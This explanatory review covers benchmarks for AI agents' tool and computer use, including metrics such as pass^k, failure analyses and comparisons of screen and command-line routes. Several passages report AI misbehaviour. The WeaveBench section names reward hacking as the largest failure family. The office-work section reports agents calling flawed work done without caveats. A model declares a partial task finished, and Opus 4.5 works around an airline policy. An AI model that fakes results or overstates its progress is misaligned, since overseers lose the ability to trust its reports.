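*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores several stages of tool use separately. It contains 5,670 requests covering 1,228 tools in ten areas such as travel and finance, along with the correct calls for each request. Its measures include whether a model picks exactly the right set of tools, whether its arguments match, and whether its final answer is correct. In the main test, the model sees all the tools from the relevant area, about 120 on average. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked exactly the right tools for 85.1% of plainly worded requests whose calls did not depend on one another. Its final answers were correct more often, 91.1% of the time, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer with a different set of tools or from what it already knows.

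### Customers, rules and repeated success

In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent can talk to the customer or call tools that read and change a database, which neither of them sees directly. It must follow a written policy. Each of the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks has only one correct outcome. The agent passes if the final database matches that outcome exactly and its messages contain the required facts, such as the amount of a refund. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor τ²-bench adds technical support for a telecom company, where the customer can call tools as well.

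A company that serves thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed. It differs from the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate is

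pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is thus the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes.

Results for Claude Opus 5 on another benchmark, Toolathlon, provide a worked case. Anthropic ran each of its 108 tasks three times and reported pass^1, pass@3 and pass^3 in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. From those three figures one can recover how many tasks succeeded three times, twice, once or never, and then calculate pass^2, which the card doesn't give:

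| Successes in three runs | Tasks | Contribution to pass^1 | Contribution to pass^2 | Contribution to pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over 108 tasks | | 80.6% | 75.9% | 73.1% |

If every task had the same 80.6% chance of success, all three runs would succeed only 52% of the time. The actual figure is 73.1% because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Opus 5 failed 63 runs, and 42 of them came from the 14 tasks it never solved. Most of its failures were therefore consistent, so retrying would not have helped much. GPT-4o's results in 2024 were far more erratic. It completed over 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its rate of succeeding on all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

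τ-bench's requirement of a single correct outcome can penalise a resourceful agent. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic on an airline task where the expected response is to refuse, because the policy forbids changes to a basic economy booking. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin first, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights. Someone reading only the score would take this for a failure to follow the rules.

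### Scores on larger sets of tools

Three newer benchmarks require agents to coordinate many more tools. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, whose tasks span 32 applications and 604 tools. Two-thirds of the tasks start in applications that already contain realistic data, such as a course with dozens of students. The instructions are often short and incomplete. For example, one task is to update a candidate table, and the agent has to infer the format from existing entries. A script then checks the final state of the applications.

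MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach external tools. Each task requires two to eight tools, and the agent is also given an average of about eleven distractors, tools the task doesn't require. The request never names a tool. In one task, the agent must find the start date of an advertising campaign in the note-taking program Notion. It needs `post-database-query`, but `retrieve-a-database` is also available. A language model checks the final answer against a list of expected facts, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit.

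AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, simulates a company with 47 applications. The agent must search for the right API endpoints, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, obey several layers of business policy and ignore planted distractions. It passes only if every check succeeds.

| Benchmark | Tools per task | Scores from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | 6 to 37 | Claude Opus 5: 85.8%; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% |
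| Toolathlon-Verified | 28 to 128 in the original version | Claude Opus 5: 80.6%; Claude Fable 5.1: 77.8% |
| AutomationBench | Dozens of endpoints, which the agent must find | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4%; Claude Opus 5: 26.9% |

The AutomationBench scores and Fable 5.1's Toolathlon score come from Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1. The other scores come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Safety filters ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 Toolathlon runs, and those four count as failures. Opus 5 ran without the filters, so the difference between the two models' Toolathlon scores is weak evidence about their tool use.

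Different pass rules explain part of the gap between benchmark scores. Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models on MCP-Atlas in May 2026, counting a task as passed if the model earned at least 75% of the credit. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of tasks, but would have passed 71.2% if the threshold had been 90%. AutomationBench counts only fully completed tasks, so its low scores don't imply that agents get most of their calls wrong.

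Faulty tasks can also look like poor tool use. In 2025 the best model completed 38.6% of the tasks in the original Toolathlon. For Toolathlon-Verified, released in June 2026, people reviewed and corrected the prompts, expected answers and checking scripts. The website Agentpedia lists Opus 4.8 at 59.9% on Toolathlon, apparently the original version, and Anthropic reports 79.9% for the same model on the verified one. The harness or settings may have differed too, but if the corrections explain most of the gap, faults in the benchmark caused up to half of this model's failures on the original version.

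### Which features of a task lower success

Researchers have varied some of the features that make tool calls hard, but have only observed others alongside failures. The most informative experiment here is He and colleagues' test of wording. They wrote two versions of the same request with the same correct calls: a direct one that spells out what the user needs, and an indirect one that leaves it to be inferred. For example, "sort hotels by review score" becomes "hotels with good record". They also tested requests in which later calls need the output of earlier ones. The table shows how often models picked exactly the right tools:

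| Model | Direct request, independent calls | Indirect request, independent calls | Dependent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 69.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| Average of ten models | 78.7% | 31.4% | 73.1% |

Indirect wording lowered success by 47 percentage points on average. The measure accepts only one set of tools for each request, so some of that drop may come from requests that other sets could reasonably satisfy. But the final answers also got worse, with Claude 4's accuracy falling from 90.5% to 51.7%. These models date from 2025, so the effect may be smaller today.

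Arguments that depend on earlier results lowered scores much less, by about 6 points on average, and Kimi K2 did slightly better with them. This comparison is less controlled than the one for wording because the dependent calls belong to different tasks. It also measures which tools a model picks, while dependence should mainly affect the arguments. On that measure, Claude 4 fell from 83.9% to 77.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 80.9%.

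**The effect of the number of tools on offer** is harder to assess. He and colleagues varied the size of the pool from which a search program picked tools, but always showed the model 20. With one of the search programs, expanding the pool from the tools in one area to the full set lowered Claude 4's rate of exact matches on direct requests from 85.2% to 78.5%. The larger pool mainly made the search program more likely to miss a tool the model needed, so we can't tell from this result whether a longer list confuses the model.

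The search program severely limited performance when requests were indirect. It found only 58.5% of the necessary tools even within the right area, and Claude 4's exact matches fell to 3.1%, compared with 44.5% when it saw all the area's tools. Searching again before each step largely solved the problem. In a test with a different search program, Claude 4 reached 47.2% with repeated searches and 3.1% with a single search. Someone who saw only the final scores could easily blame the model for failing to select tools it never saw.

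Bandi and colleagues included distractors in every MCP-Atlas task but left a comparison of performance with and without them to future work. OSWorld-MCP does test tool filtering, but with agents that can also use the screen.

**Near-duplicate tools** appear in failed runs, but none of these benchmarks added or removed them while keeping the task the same. He et al. saw models confuse a Spotify search with a YouTube Music search. They had already deleted tools with identical functions, so their results probably understate the problem in a real company's toolset. In MCP-Atlas, choosing the wrong tool accounted for 9.0% of failures, or about 3% of all runs, but this includes cases where the chosen tool was nothing like the right one.

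Vague tool descriptions are a plausible cause of failure, but TRAJECT-Bench deliberately excludes them. One original description gave little more than "Get price (symbol)". The researchers ran the tool, found that it returned at most 50 items per page, along with a currency and a time, and added this to the description. They made similar repairs to other tools before testing any model. The large effect of indirect requests therefore doesn't show how vague tool descriptions affect models, since such descriptions obscure what the tool does rather than what the user wants.

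Handling **hidden state** also depends on what the agent can observe. Lu and colleagues found that tasks with unstated dependencies between tools were difficult, but those tasks may differ from the easier ones in other ways. A controlled test would give an agent the same task with and without a description of the system's current state.

Yao and colleagues tested whether agents use written policies by deleting the policy from the agent's prompt and scoring the results as before. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks and from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. The weaker GPT-3.5, which scored only 10.8% on airline tasks with the policy, lost 1.2 points without it. This shows that GPT-4o was using the airline's unusual rules and that common sense was mostly enough for retail tasks. It doesn't show how much harder the rules made the tasks, which would require a comparison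 with versions in which the rules didn't apply.

### When the test is also about length

Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 3.8 turns on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 26.8 on Toolathlon's. In a run that long, an agent can write every call correctly and still fail. Li and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect the work of more than ten developers in a Notion table. It produced 91 rows instead of 116 because it didn't look through all the files. In another task, a model from xAI analysed the hit songs of 1940, then told the user that the job was finished and that the same steps would work for 1941 to 1949.

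In TRAJECT-Bench, every model did worse as tasks required more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five. He and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck between short and medium-length chains, but a constant error rate would produce the same pattern, as it does with clicks. If each tool call succeeds 90% of the time, task success falls from 73% with three tools to 59% with five, 48% with seven and 39% with nine. The first drop is the largest even though every step is equally hard. The results for o4-mini and Kimi K2 are better evidence that length itself has an effect, because both models collapsed beyond seven tools, where a constant error rate predicts a gentler decline.

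Task length doesn't fully explain difficulty either. Li and colleagues divided Toolathlon's tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns models took. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest third than on the middle third. One possible reason is that models sometimes stopped before exploring enough. This would also distort the grouping, because a hard task that many models abandoned early would be counted as short.

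Errors in tool calls are difficult to interpret in long runs. Most models on Toolathlon succeeded less often in runs that contained a failed call, but models that made more execution errors overall were not clearly worse. Harder tasks may produce more errors, and an agent can learn from an error message how a tool works. Calls to tools that don't exist were a clearer sign of weakness, and the leading models made few of them. Most models also succeeded less often in runs with very long outputs, which made up roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model.

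Bandi and colleagues tried to separate tool-use failures from other failures by using a language model to label the main cause of each one. Across 20 models, tool calls accounted for 36.7% of the labels: not using tools at all (10.5%), failing to recover from errors (10.3%), choosing the wrong tool (9.0%) and giving wrong arguments (6.9%). The other 63.3% were what the researchers call cognitive causes, such as stopping early (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining results wrongly (12.0%).

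The split depends on whether reading a tool's output counts as part of the call. Bandi and colleagues class misreading the output as a cognitive failure. Counting it as tool-related, in line with the seven stages above, raises the tool-related share to 44.3%. The frequency of tool-related failures also varied widely between models. They affected about 5% of all runs by Muse Spark but 32% of those by o3 Pro, an older OpenAI reasoning model that often answered without calling any tool.

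Among stronger models, the main cause of failure can change while the pass rate changes little. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early on about 84 of the 1,000 tasks, and its successor Opus 4.7 on only about 8. But failures from combining results wrongly rose from about 20 tasks to 52, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points, from 76.8% to 79.1%. Some runs that would have ended early with Opus 4.6 probably now reach the final answer but get it wrong.

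## Choosing between the screen and programmatic tools

A computer-use agent with both a screen and programmatic tools must decide at every step which to use. In the travel expense claim, it could read the March charges off the bank's website or call `get_posted_charges`. It could attach the receipts with the portal's upload button or with a command, if one exists.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. At each step the model receives the instruction, a one-line summary of every earlier action, the last four screenshots, and up to 18 tools that a search program picked for the current application. It replies with one action, either a tool call or a screen action such as a click. Each screenshot takes up about 2,000 tokens (the units of data a model reads), and one tool call can replace several clicks and the screenshots between them. But tools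 exist only for some applications, and a tool's reply doesn't show the agent what has changed on the screen.

### What each route hides

A screenshot shows only what the application has drawn, and a command returns only what its designer made available. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, list 19 operations that tie an agent to one route or the other. Four of them show the pattern:

| What the agent needs to know or do | Route | Why the other route fails |
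|---|---|---|
| Read the exact data a website received | Commands | The page shows a simplified version |
| Check that a saved file follows its format's rules | Commands | An editor can break the rules without a warning |
| Find a fault in how something looks | Screen | The fault exists only in the drawn image |
| Make a spreadsheet recalculate | Screen | Changing the file on disk doesn't trigger it |

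A command can also appear to work when it hasn't. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform for IT support, where an administrator can temporarily act as another user. An agent in the browser needed two clicks to do this. An agent working from the command line sent a request to what looked like the right address and got back the standard success code, but nothing changed, because the browser's cookies carry that setting.

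An agent that uses both the screen and programmatic tools can see two different versions of the same file. In one WeaveBench run, GPT-5.4 edited a document with a command and then looked at it in LibreOffice, which still displayed the old version. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure, and overwrote the correct file with a stale one. Such mismatches made up 4.0% of failures across the 13 models that Li and colleagues compared.

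### Adding tools to OSWorld

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 158 tools alongside the screen and tested the agents on 361 OSWorld tasks. They chose the tools from 264 candidates. OpenAI's o3 had written 72 of these while solving OSWorld tasks, and the rest came from existing MCP servers. Reviewers removed duplicates and any tool that served only one task, but kept 25 as distractors. They judged that tools would make 250 of the tasks substantially quicker but not speed up the other 111.

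The table gives results averaged over three runs, with a limit of 50 steps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The last two columns concern the tool invocation rate, explained below.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Tool invocation rate | Rate divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 21.5% | 79% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 21.0% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 10.9% | 74% |
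| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 29.5% | 75% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 29.0% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 84% |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 35.3% | 71% |

The models that gained the most from tools were poor at screen control. Tools added 12.4 points to o3 alone but only 2.4 to Agent-S2.5, which runs on o3 but leaves grounding to a separate model. The tools seem to have helped o3 mainly by replacing clicks it would have missed. Qwen2.5-VL was just as poor at screen control but gained almost nothing, and it took more steps with tools than without.

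Jia and colleagues also wanted to measure whether agents know when to call a tool. They defined the tool invocation rate as

TIR = (*n<sub>t</sub>* + *n<sub>g</sub>*) / (*N<sub>t</sub>* + *N<sub>g</sub>*)

Here *N<sub>t</sub>* is the number of tasks that tools help with (250), and *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number they don't (111). The numerator counts the tasks the agent solved by the expected route, where *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of tool-friendly tasks it solved with at least one tool call and *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of other tasks it solved without any. For Claude Sonnet 4, *n<sub>t</sub>* was 35.3% of 250 and *n<sub>g</sub>* was 38.7% of 111, which gives (88.3 + 43.0) / 361, or 36.3%.

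Because the numerator counts only solved tasks, the rate can never exceed accuracy. An agent that called the right tool on all 250 tool-friendly tasks but failed them would get no credit for those choices. Jia and colleagues found that the rate rises with accuracy and took this as strong support for the design of their tools, but part of that correlation comes from the formula itself.

The formula also makes 36.3% easy to misread. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 43.3% of the tasks and took the expected route on 84% of those, so 36.3% is the share of all tasks that it solved by the expected route. Fan and colleagues cite it as the share of tasks on which strong models call tools. Dividing each agent's rate by its accuracy, which gives the 84% here, removes the link built into the formula, and the relationship with accuracy largely disappears. Agent-S2.5, which solved the most tasks, has the lowest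 ratio. The ratio excludes failed tasks, so it can't show how often a poor choice of route caused a failure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when it saw all 158 tool descriptions instead of the usual list, which a search program filtered for the current application. The whole drop came from tasks that tools help, where accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. This is more direct evidence that long lists hurt than TRAJECT-Bench provides, because models there always saw 20 tools, even when the pool grew. But it concerns only one model, and shuffling the filtered list raised that model's accuracy to 22.7%, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

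**Tasks that need several tools** were hard both with tools and by screen alone. On tasks with four rounds of tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4 solved none by screen alone and 16.7% with tools. Jia and colleagues suspect that agents find it harder to combine tools than to combine screen actions. However, accuracy by screen alone also fell as the number of useful tools rose, so the tasks with more tools were harder even without using them.

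### Missing, unused and misused tools

An agent can fail to benefit from tools because no tool exists for the job, because it doesn't call the one it has, or because it calls that tool wrongly. If an expense portal has no tool for attaching receipts, an agent restricted to tools can't attach them, however well it writes its calls. The remedy is to build the tool or give the agent another way to attach receipts.

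In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop programs. The agent completed 70.65% of tasks with screen control and shell commands, 53.23% with MCP tools alone, and 75.12% with all three. Missing tools caused about 45 failures (48.42%) in the MCP-only runs, but about two when the agent could also use the screen.

Bechard and colleagues found a larger gap with newer models. On ServiceNow, agents with 83 tools completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of tasks, depending on the model, while agents that could write their own commands completed between 73.6% and 79.1%. When asked to order an iPad, an agent with the 83 tools found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket and failed the task.

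A large set of tools doesn't necessarily cover the work. On ERPNext, a program for running a business, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55.6% of tasks with only seven tools, because those tools could read and change any kind of record. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the specialised tools with a single general one that could send any request to the platform, it closed nearly the whole gap. The models were evidently able to do most of these tasks, but the specialised tools didn't support them.

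The form of a set of tools can affect an agent's performance even when the operations are the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares MCP with command-line versions of the same capabilities. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 through MCP and 56.7 through commands. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it did slightly better through MCP, scoring 64.4 against 59.5. A test of one model in one environment is therefore weak evidence about which form is better in general.

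Agents can fail to use the tools available to them. Fan and colleagues ran two small Qwen models on 309 of the OSWorld-MCP tasks, 230 of which had at least one applicable tool. The model that reasons in writing before it acts called a tool on 55 of those 230 tasks (23.9%). It called none in the media player VLC, where 16 of the 17 tasks had an applicable tool.

Adding the tools still raised this model's accuracy from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the accuracy of the version without written reasoning fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. Tool calls can't explain all of either change, because the results for individual applications imply that about 1.8 of the 4.0 points gained, and about 4.5 of the 5.9 points lost, came from applications where the model called no tools. The longer prompt may have altered how the models used the screen, and some of the difference is probably chance.

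To see whether more tool use would help, Fan and colleagues trained the reasoning model with a bonus for new tool calls that ran successfully. Its use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on tasks outside the training set didn't improve. At least 98% of the calls ran without an error, but the server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing. None of 23 find-and-replace calls that used search patterns did what the task required, and neither did any of 16 file conversions. These results suggest that choosing a tool and using it correctly are separate abilities, at least in a model this small.

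Tool usage alone is a poor guide to how much bad choices lower an agent's success rate, because an agent that ignores a tool may still finish the task on screen. Bechard and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one using a browser and the other a command line. Of 330 ServiceNow tasks, 55 were solved only by the command-line agent and 51 only by the browser agent. Always picking the agent that succeeded would solve 89.1% of the tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 had both the browser and the command line, it solved 72.1%, slightly fewer than with either alone. It made 82% of its calls in the browser, although its instructions favoured commands for handling data, and it sometimes spent 30 to 50 calls on a filter that a few commands could have set.

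The 89.1% overstates what good choices could achieve, because picking the better of two runs raises the score even when both use the same route. But Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, did benefit from having the choice. It reached 83.0% with both routes, compared with 77.6% in the browser and 79.1% by command. *HybridCUA* (2026) reports that a model trained on when and how to mix the routes completed more tasks than the base model. ToolCUA is another attempt to teach this decision.

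Evaluators also need to check which route an agent took. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 had a dedicated screenshot tool but took screenshots through the command line 2.2 times as often as through that tool. Screen work made up 33.9% of its actions when counted by tool name, but 62.9% when counted by what each call did.

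### The same tasks by screen and by command-line skill

The matched comparison by Zhou and colleagues restricts each agent to one route across 440 tasks in 18 applications, including the sound editor Audacity and the design program FreeCAD. Screen agents could use only the visible interface. Command-line agents could change a file only through command-line skills, which are packaged commands for each application, and could not write their own code to edit it.

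The best screen agent, running on GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of tasks. The best command-line agent passed every check on 48.2%. This understates the difference between the routes because the command-line agent ran on a newer model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% using the screen but 24.3% with command-line skills, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.9% and 24.3%. The command-line agents were faster. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task, while GPT-5.4 took over seven and a half minutes using the screen.

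Zhou and colleagues then labelled 80 failed runs each from the strongest command-line agent and the strongest screen agent. For the command-line agent, 93.8% of failures came from skills that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one run, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file, but the skill tried to read the file in the wrong format and crashed. Of the screen agent's failures, 61.3% were errors in carrying out the workflow, such as leaving out a confirmation or stopping early, and 38.7% were errors in finding the right menu or control.

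Some of these failures result from how the verifier identifies objects. One task was to create a sphere labelled "Planet". The command-line agent did this, but also used "Planet" as the object's internal name. The verifier checked for the internal name "Sphere", which the graphical interface assigns automatically and the instruction never mentioned.

To measure how much the missing skills lowered the agent's success rate, Zhou and colleagues added them. GPT-5.5 read the verifiers' code and compared each check with what the skills could produce. The original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired the skills until they could satisfy every check, and the same agent's success rate rose to 69.3%.

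| Type of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original skills (GPT-5.5) | Repaired skills (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The 69.3% is a diagnostic upper bound, an estimate of how well this agent could do if missing skills were no longer an obstacle. It doesn't predict how an agent would do with skills built in the ordinary way, because the repairs used knowledge of exactly what the tests would check. A developer preparing for unknown tasks wouldn't have that knowledge. The result also doesn't show that agents do better with commands than with the screen, because the screen agent received no comparable help. In a separate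 test on 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave the screen agent written steps naming the menus and dialogs. Its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although it finished about a fifth faster.

The repair also tests the error labels. If missing or faulty skills were the only obstacle in 93.8% of the command-line failures, fixing them should have raised success from 48.2% to nearly 97%, but the repair removed only about 41% of the failures. Many runs must have had another problem hidden by the faulty skill, such as the agent choosing the wrong skill or combining skills badly. The repairs may also have introduced faults, since success fell on documents and spreadsheets. Missing or faulty skills were a major cause of failure here, but they were the only cause less often than the labels suggest.

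The restriction to packaged skills matters as much as the command line, because an agent that can write its own code can often build a tool it lacks. Li and colleagues reran OSWorld with GPT-5.5 as an agent that could write any code but never saw the screen. It completed 79.1% of tasks, compared with 77.3% for the same model working by screen, and needed about half as many steps. A single language-model judge scored both agents.

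Code is particularly useful when a task involves many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares screen-based and command-line agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line. The command-line agents outscored the screen-based ones by about 52 percentage points on tasks such as totalling or ranking records, and by about 41 on filtering by several conditions. The best command-line agent still completed only 68.9% of the tasks.

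### Tasks that require both routes

WeaveBench contains 114 tasks that an agent shouldn't be able to finish using only the screen or only programmatic tools. In a typical task, the agent plays a desktop game to find a fault, corrects the source code, and plays again to confirm the repair. In others, it watches a dashboard for server errors, edits a configuration file, and returns to the dashboard. The best run on each task used a median of 76 tool calls and switched between screen and code 16 times.

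Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the highest pass rate, 41.2%, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. In OpenAI's Codex harness its pass rate was 13.2%, so the harness greatly affects these results. In a third harness, OpenClaw, its pass rate was 35.1% with both commands and the screen, 3.5% with commands alone and 1.8% with the screen alone.

Those low single-route scores mostly confirm that the task selection worked, since the researchers included only tasks that need both routes. Of the 114 tasks, 11 need both only because the agent must submit a screenshot and a structured data file. The screen-only agents also ran out of room for screenshots in the model's input before they finished, so their 1.8% score partly reflects this limit.

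Li and colleagues sorted 1,735 failed runs by three models in OpenClaw into five families. The largest, at 35.2%, was reward hacking, in which the agent produces something that looks like the required result without doing the work. Poor discipline over a long run accounted for 30.4%, most often because the agent stopped with required files still missing. Reasoning and planning errors made up about 21%, including many near misses. Visual grounding errors made up less than 4%. Roughly a tenth were tool use and execution failures, which include cases where a program was unavailable.

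When an agent uses a command where the task demands the screen, its failure may be counted in another family, depending on what it does next. The small share for tool use therefore doesn't mean that these agents chose well between the screen and programmatic tools.

### Office work by screen alone

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports far better results from newer models. The company, which tests AI models independently, built 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents saw only screenshots and acted with clicks and keystrokes, so they couldn't read the document's text directly or open its file. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and a program then checked the saved files item by item.

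GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Reading errors caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models Artificial Analysis examined. Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Agents seldom noticed their mistakes. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

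When the top models worked on the same tasks with code and no browser, they scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to half of the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On these tasks, choosing well between the two would therefore mainly cut costs and raise scores only slightly. The test didn't measure whether agents would choose well, because they never had both options at once.

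The difference in scoring explains little of the contrast with WeaveBench's 41.2%. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit, so an agent could score 98% while making a small mistake in every file. But Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks, so it must have completed nearly all of them.

Newer models explain some of the difference. On WeaveBench, in the same harness, GPT-5.1-codex passed 1.8% of tasks and the newer GPT-5.5 passed 33.3%, and later models would probably do better. The tasks matter too. GPT-5.5 completed 77.3% of OSWorld using the screen but only 33.3% of WeaveBench using both the screen and programmatic tools, and that gap must come from the tasks, the harness or the grading. The office tasks resemble OSWorld more than WeaveBench because the agent edits a few files in familiar programs and never has to carry evidence between a screen and a command line. Testing Opus 4.7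 on the office tasks and Opus 5.5 on WeaveBench, each in an unchanged harness, would show how much of the difference is due to the models.

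## Combining known skills in new tasks

An agent that chooses well between the screen and programmatic tools can still fail when a task combines its skills in a new way. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of skills that the agent has mastered separately. An agent's result on an expense claim full of receipts is therefore no evidence about combining skills if it fails because it can't reliably read a receipt, or if it succeeds after practising the whole claim in training.

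A combination can be new because it pairs skills the agent has only used separately. For example, an agent may have filtered emails and totalled receipts, but never totalled only the receipts that a filter returns. A combination can also be new because the chain of actions is longer, as when an agent that has handled claims with two receipts gets one with ten. Or only the description may be new. "Submit the claim after attaching the receipts" requires the same actions in the same order as "attach the receipts, then submit the claim", but mentions the last action first.

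Researchers first studied how models combine known skills in sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "walk twice" that a model must translate into a sequence of actions. They trained neural networks on the bare command "jump" and on many combinations of other verbs, then tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The networks almost always failed, although they were nearly perfect when the commands were split at random between training and testing. They also did poorly on commands that required more actions than any in training.

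*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with length in a larger language model. The model had to write down the last letter of each word in a list, and its training examples had at most eight words. It got 96% of eight-word lists right, 83% with nine words, 47% with ten and 5% with twelve. If its error rate per word had stayed the same as on eight-word lists, it would have got 94% of the twelve-word lists right, so errors adding up over more words can't explain the drop.

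### CompWoB

That paper's main subject is CompWoB, which applies the same idea to web agents. Furuta and colleagues started from MiniWoB, a set of about 100 small simulated web tasks such as ticking checkboxes or logging in. They chose mostly tasks that earlier agents solved at least 80% of the time, and combined two to eight of them into each new task. In one, the agent ticks some boxes, enters a password and closes a dialog, similar to logging in to a bank's website. The instructions are the original ones joined by "and then", and an attempt succeeds only if the agent completes every part.

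Each agent attempted each of the 50 combined tasks 100 times. The agents read the page's HTML and named the element to click or type into, so they could choose the wrong element but couldn't misclick by a few pixels.

The study tested two kinds of agent. Prompted agents used a general model, usually GPT-3.5, with worked examples of single tasks in the prompt. Fine-tuned agents used much smaller models, further trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of single tasks. In the main test, neither kind had been given any examples of combined tasks.

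| Agents | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, with the instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++, the best fine-tuned agent | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |
| RCI, the best prompted agent, on GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |

The prompted agents were better at single tasks and much worse at combined ones. Synapse, whose developers had tuned its prompts separately for each MiniWoB task, was the extreme case. It had the best score on single tasks, 98.5%, but with GPT-3.5 it completed only about 25% of the combined ones.

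Part of that fall comes from the set-up, because Synapse's prompt contained examples for only one part of each combined task, and RCI's for at most the first two parts. If an agent needs examples to log in reliably and doesn't get them, logging in isn't a skill it has mastered under the test's conditions. In one version of the test, which covered 20 pairs of tasks, RCI got examples for both parts and completed 46.9% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 71.5% on GPT-4.

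### What multiplying error rates explains

HTML-T5++ needs no examples in its prompt, so it allows a cleaner comparison with the product baseline (the success rate expected from multiplying the rates for the separate skills). Its success rate on each of the easy MiniWoB tasks was 1.00 to two decimal places, so any combination of them should also succeed nearly every time. The table shows its results by type of combination, with the figures for three to eight tasks calculated from the published averages.

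| Combined task | Number of tasks | Expected | Observed | Observed, with the instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy tasks | 20 | 100% | 73.9% | 36.4% |
| Three to eight easy tasks on one page | 15 | 100% | about 49% | about 12% |
| Easy tasks spread over several pages | 5 | 100% | 69.8% | 65.4% |
| One easy and one harder task | 10 | about 99% | 51.1% | about 46% |

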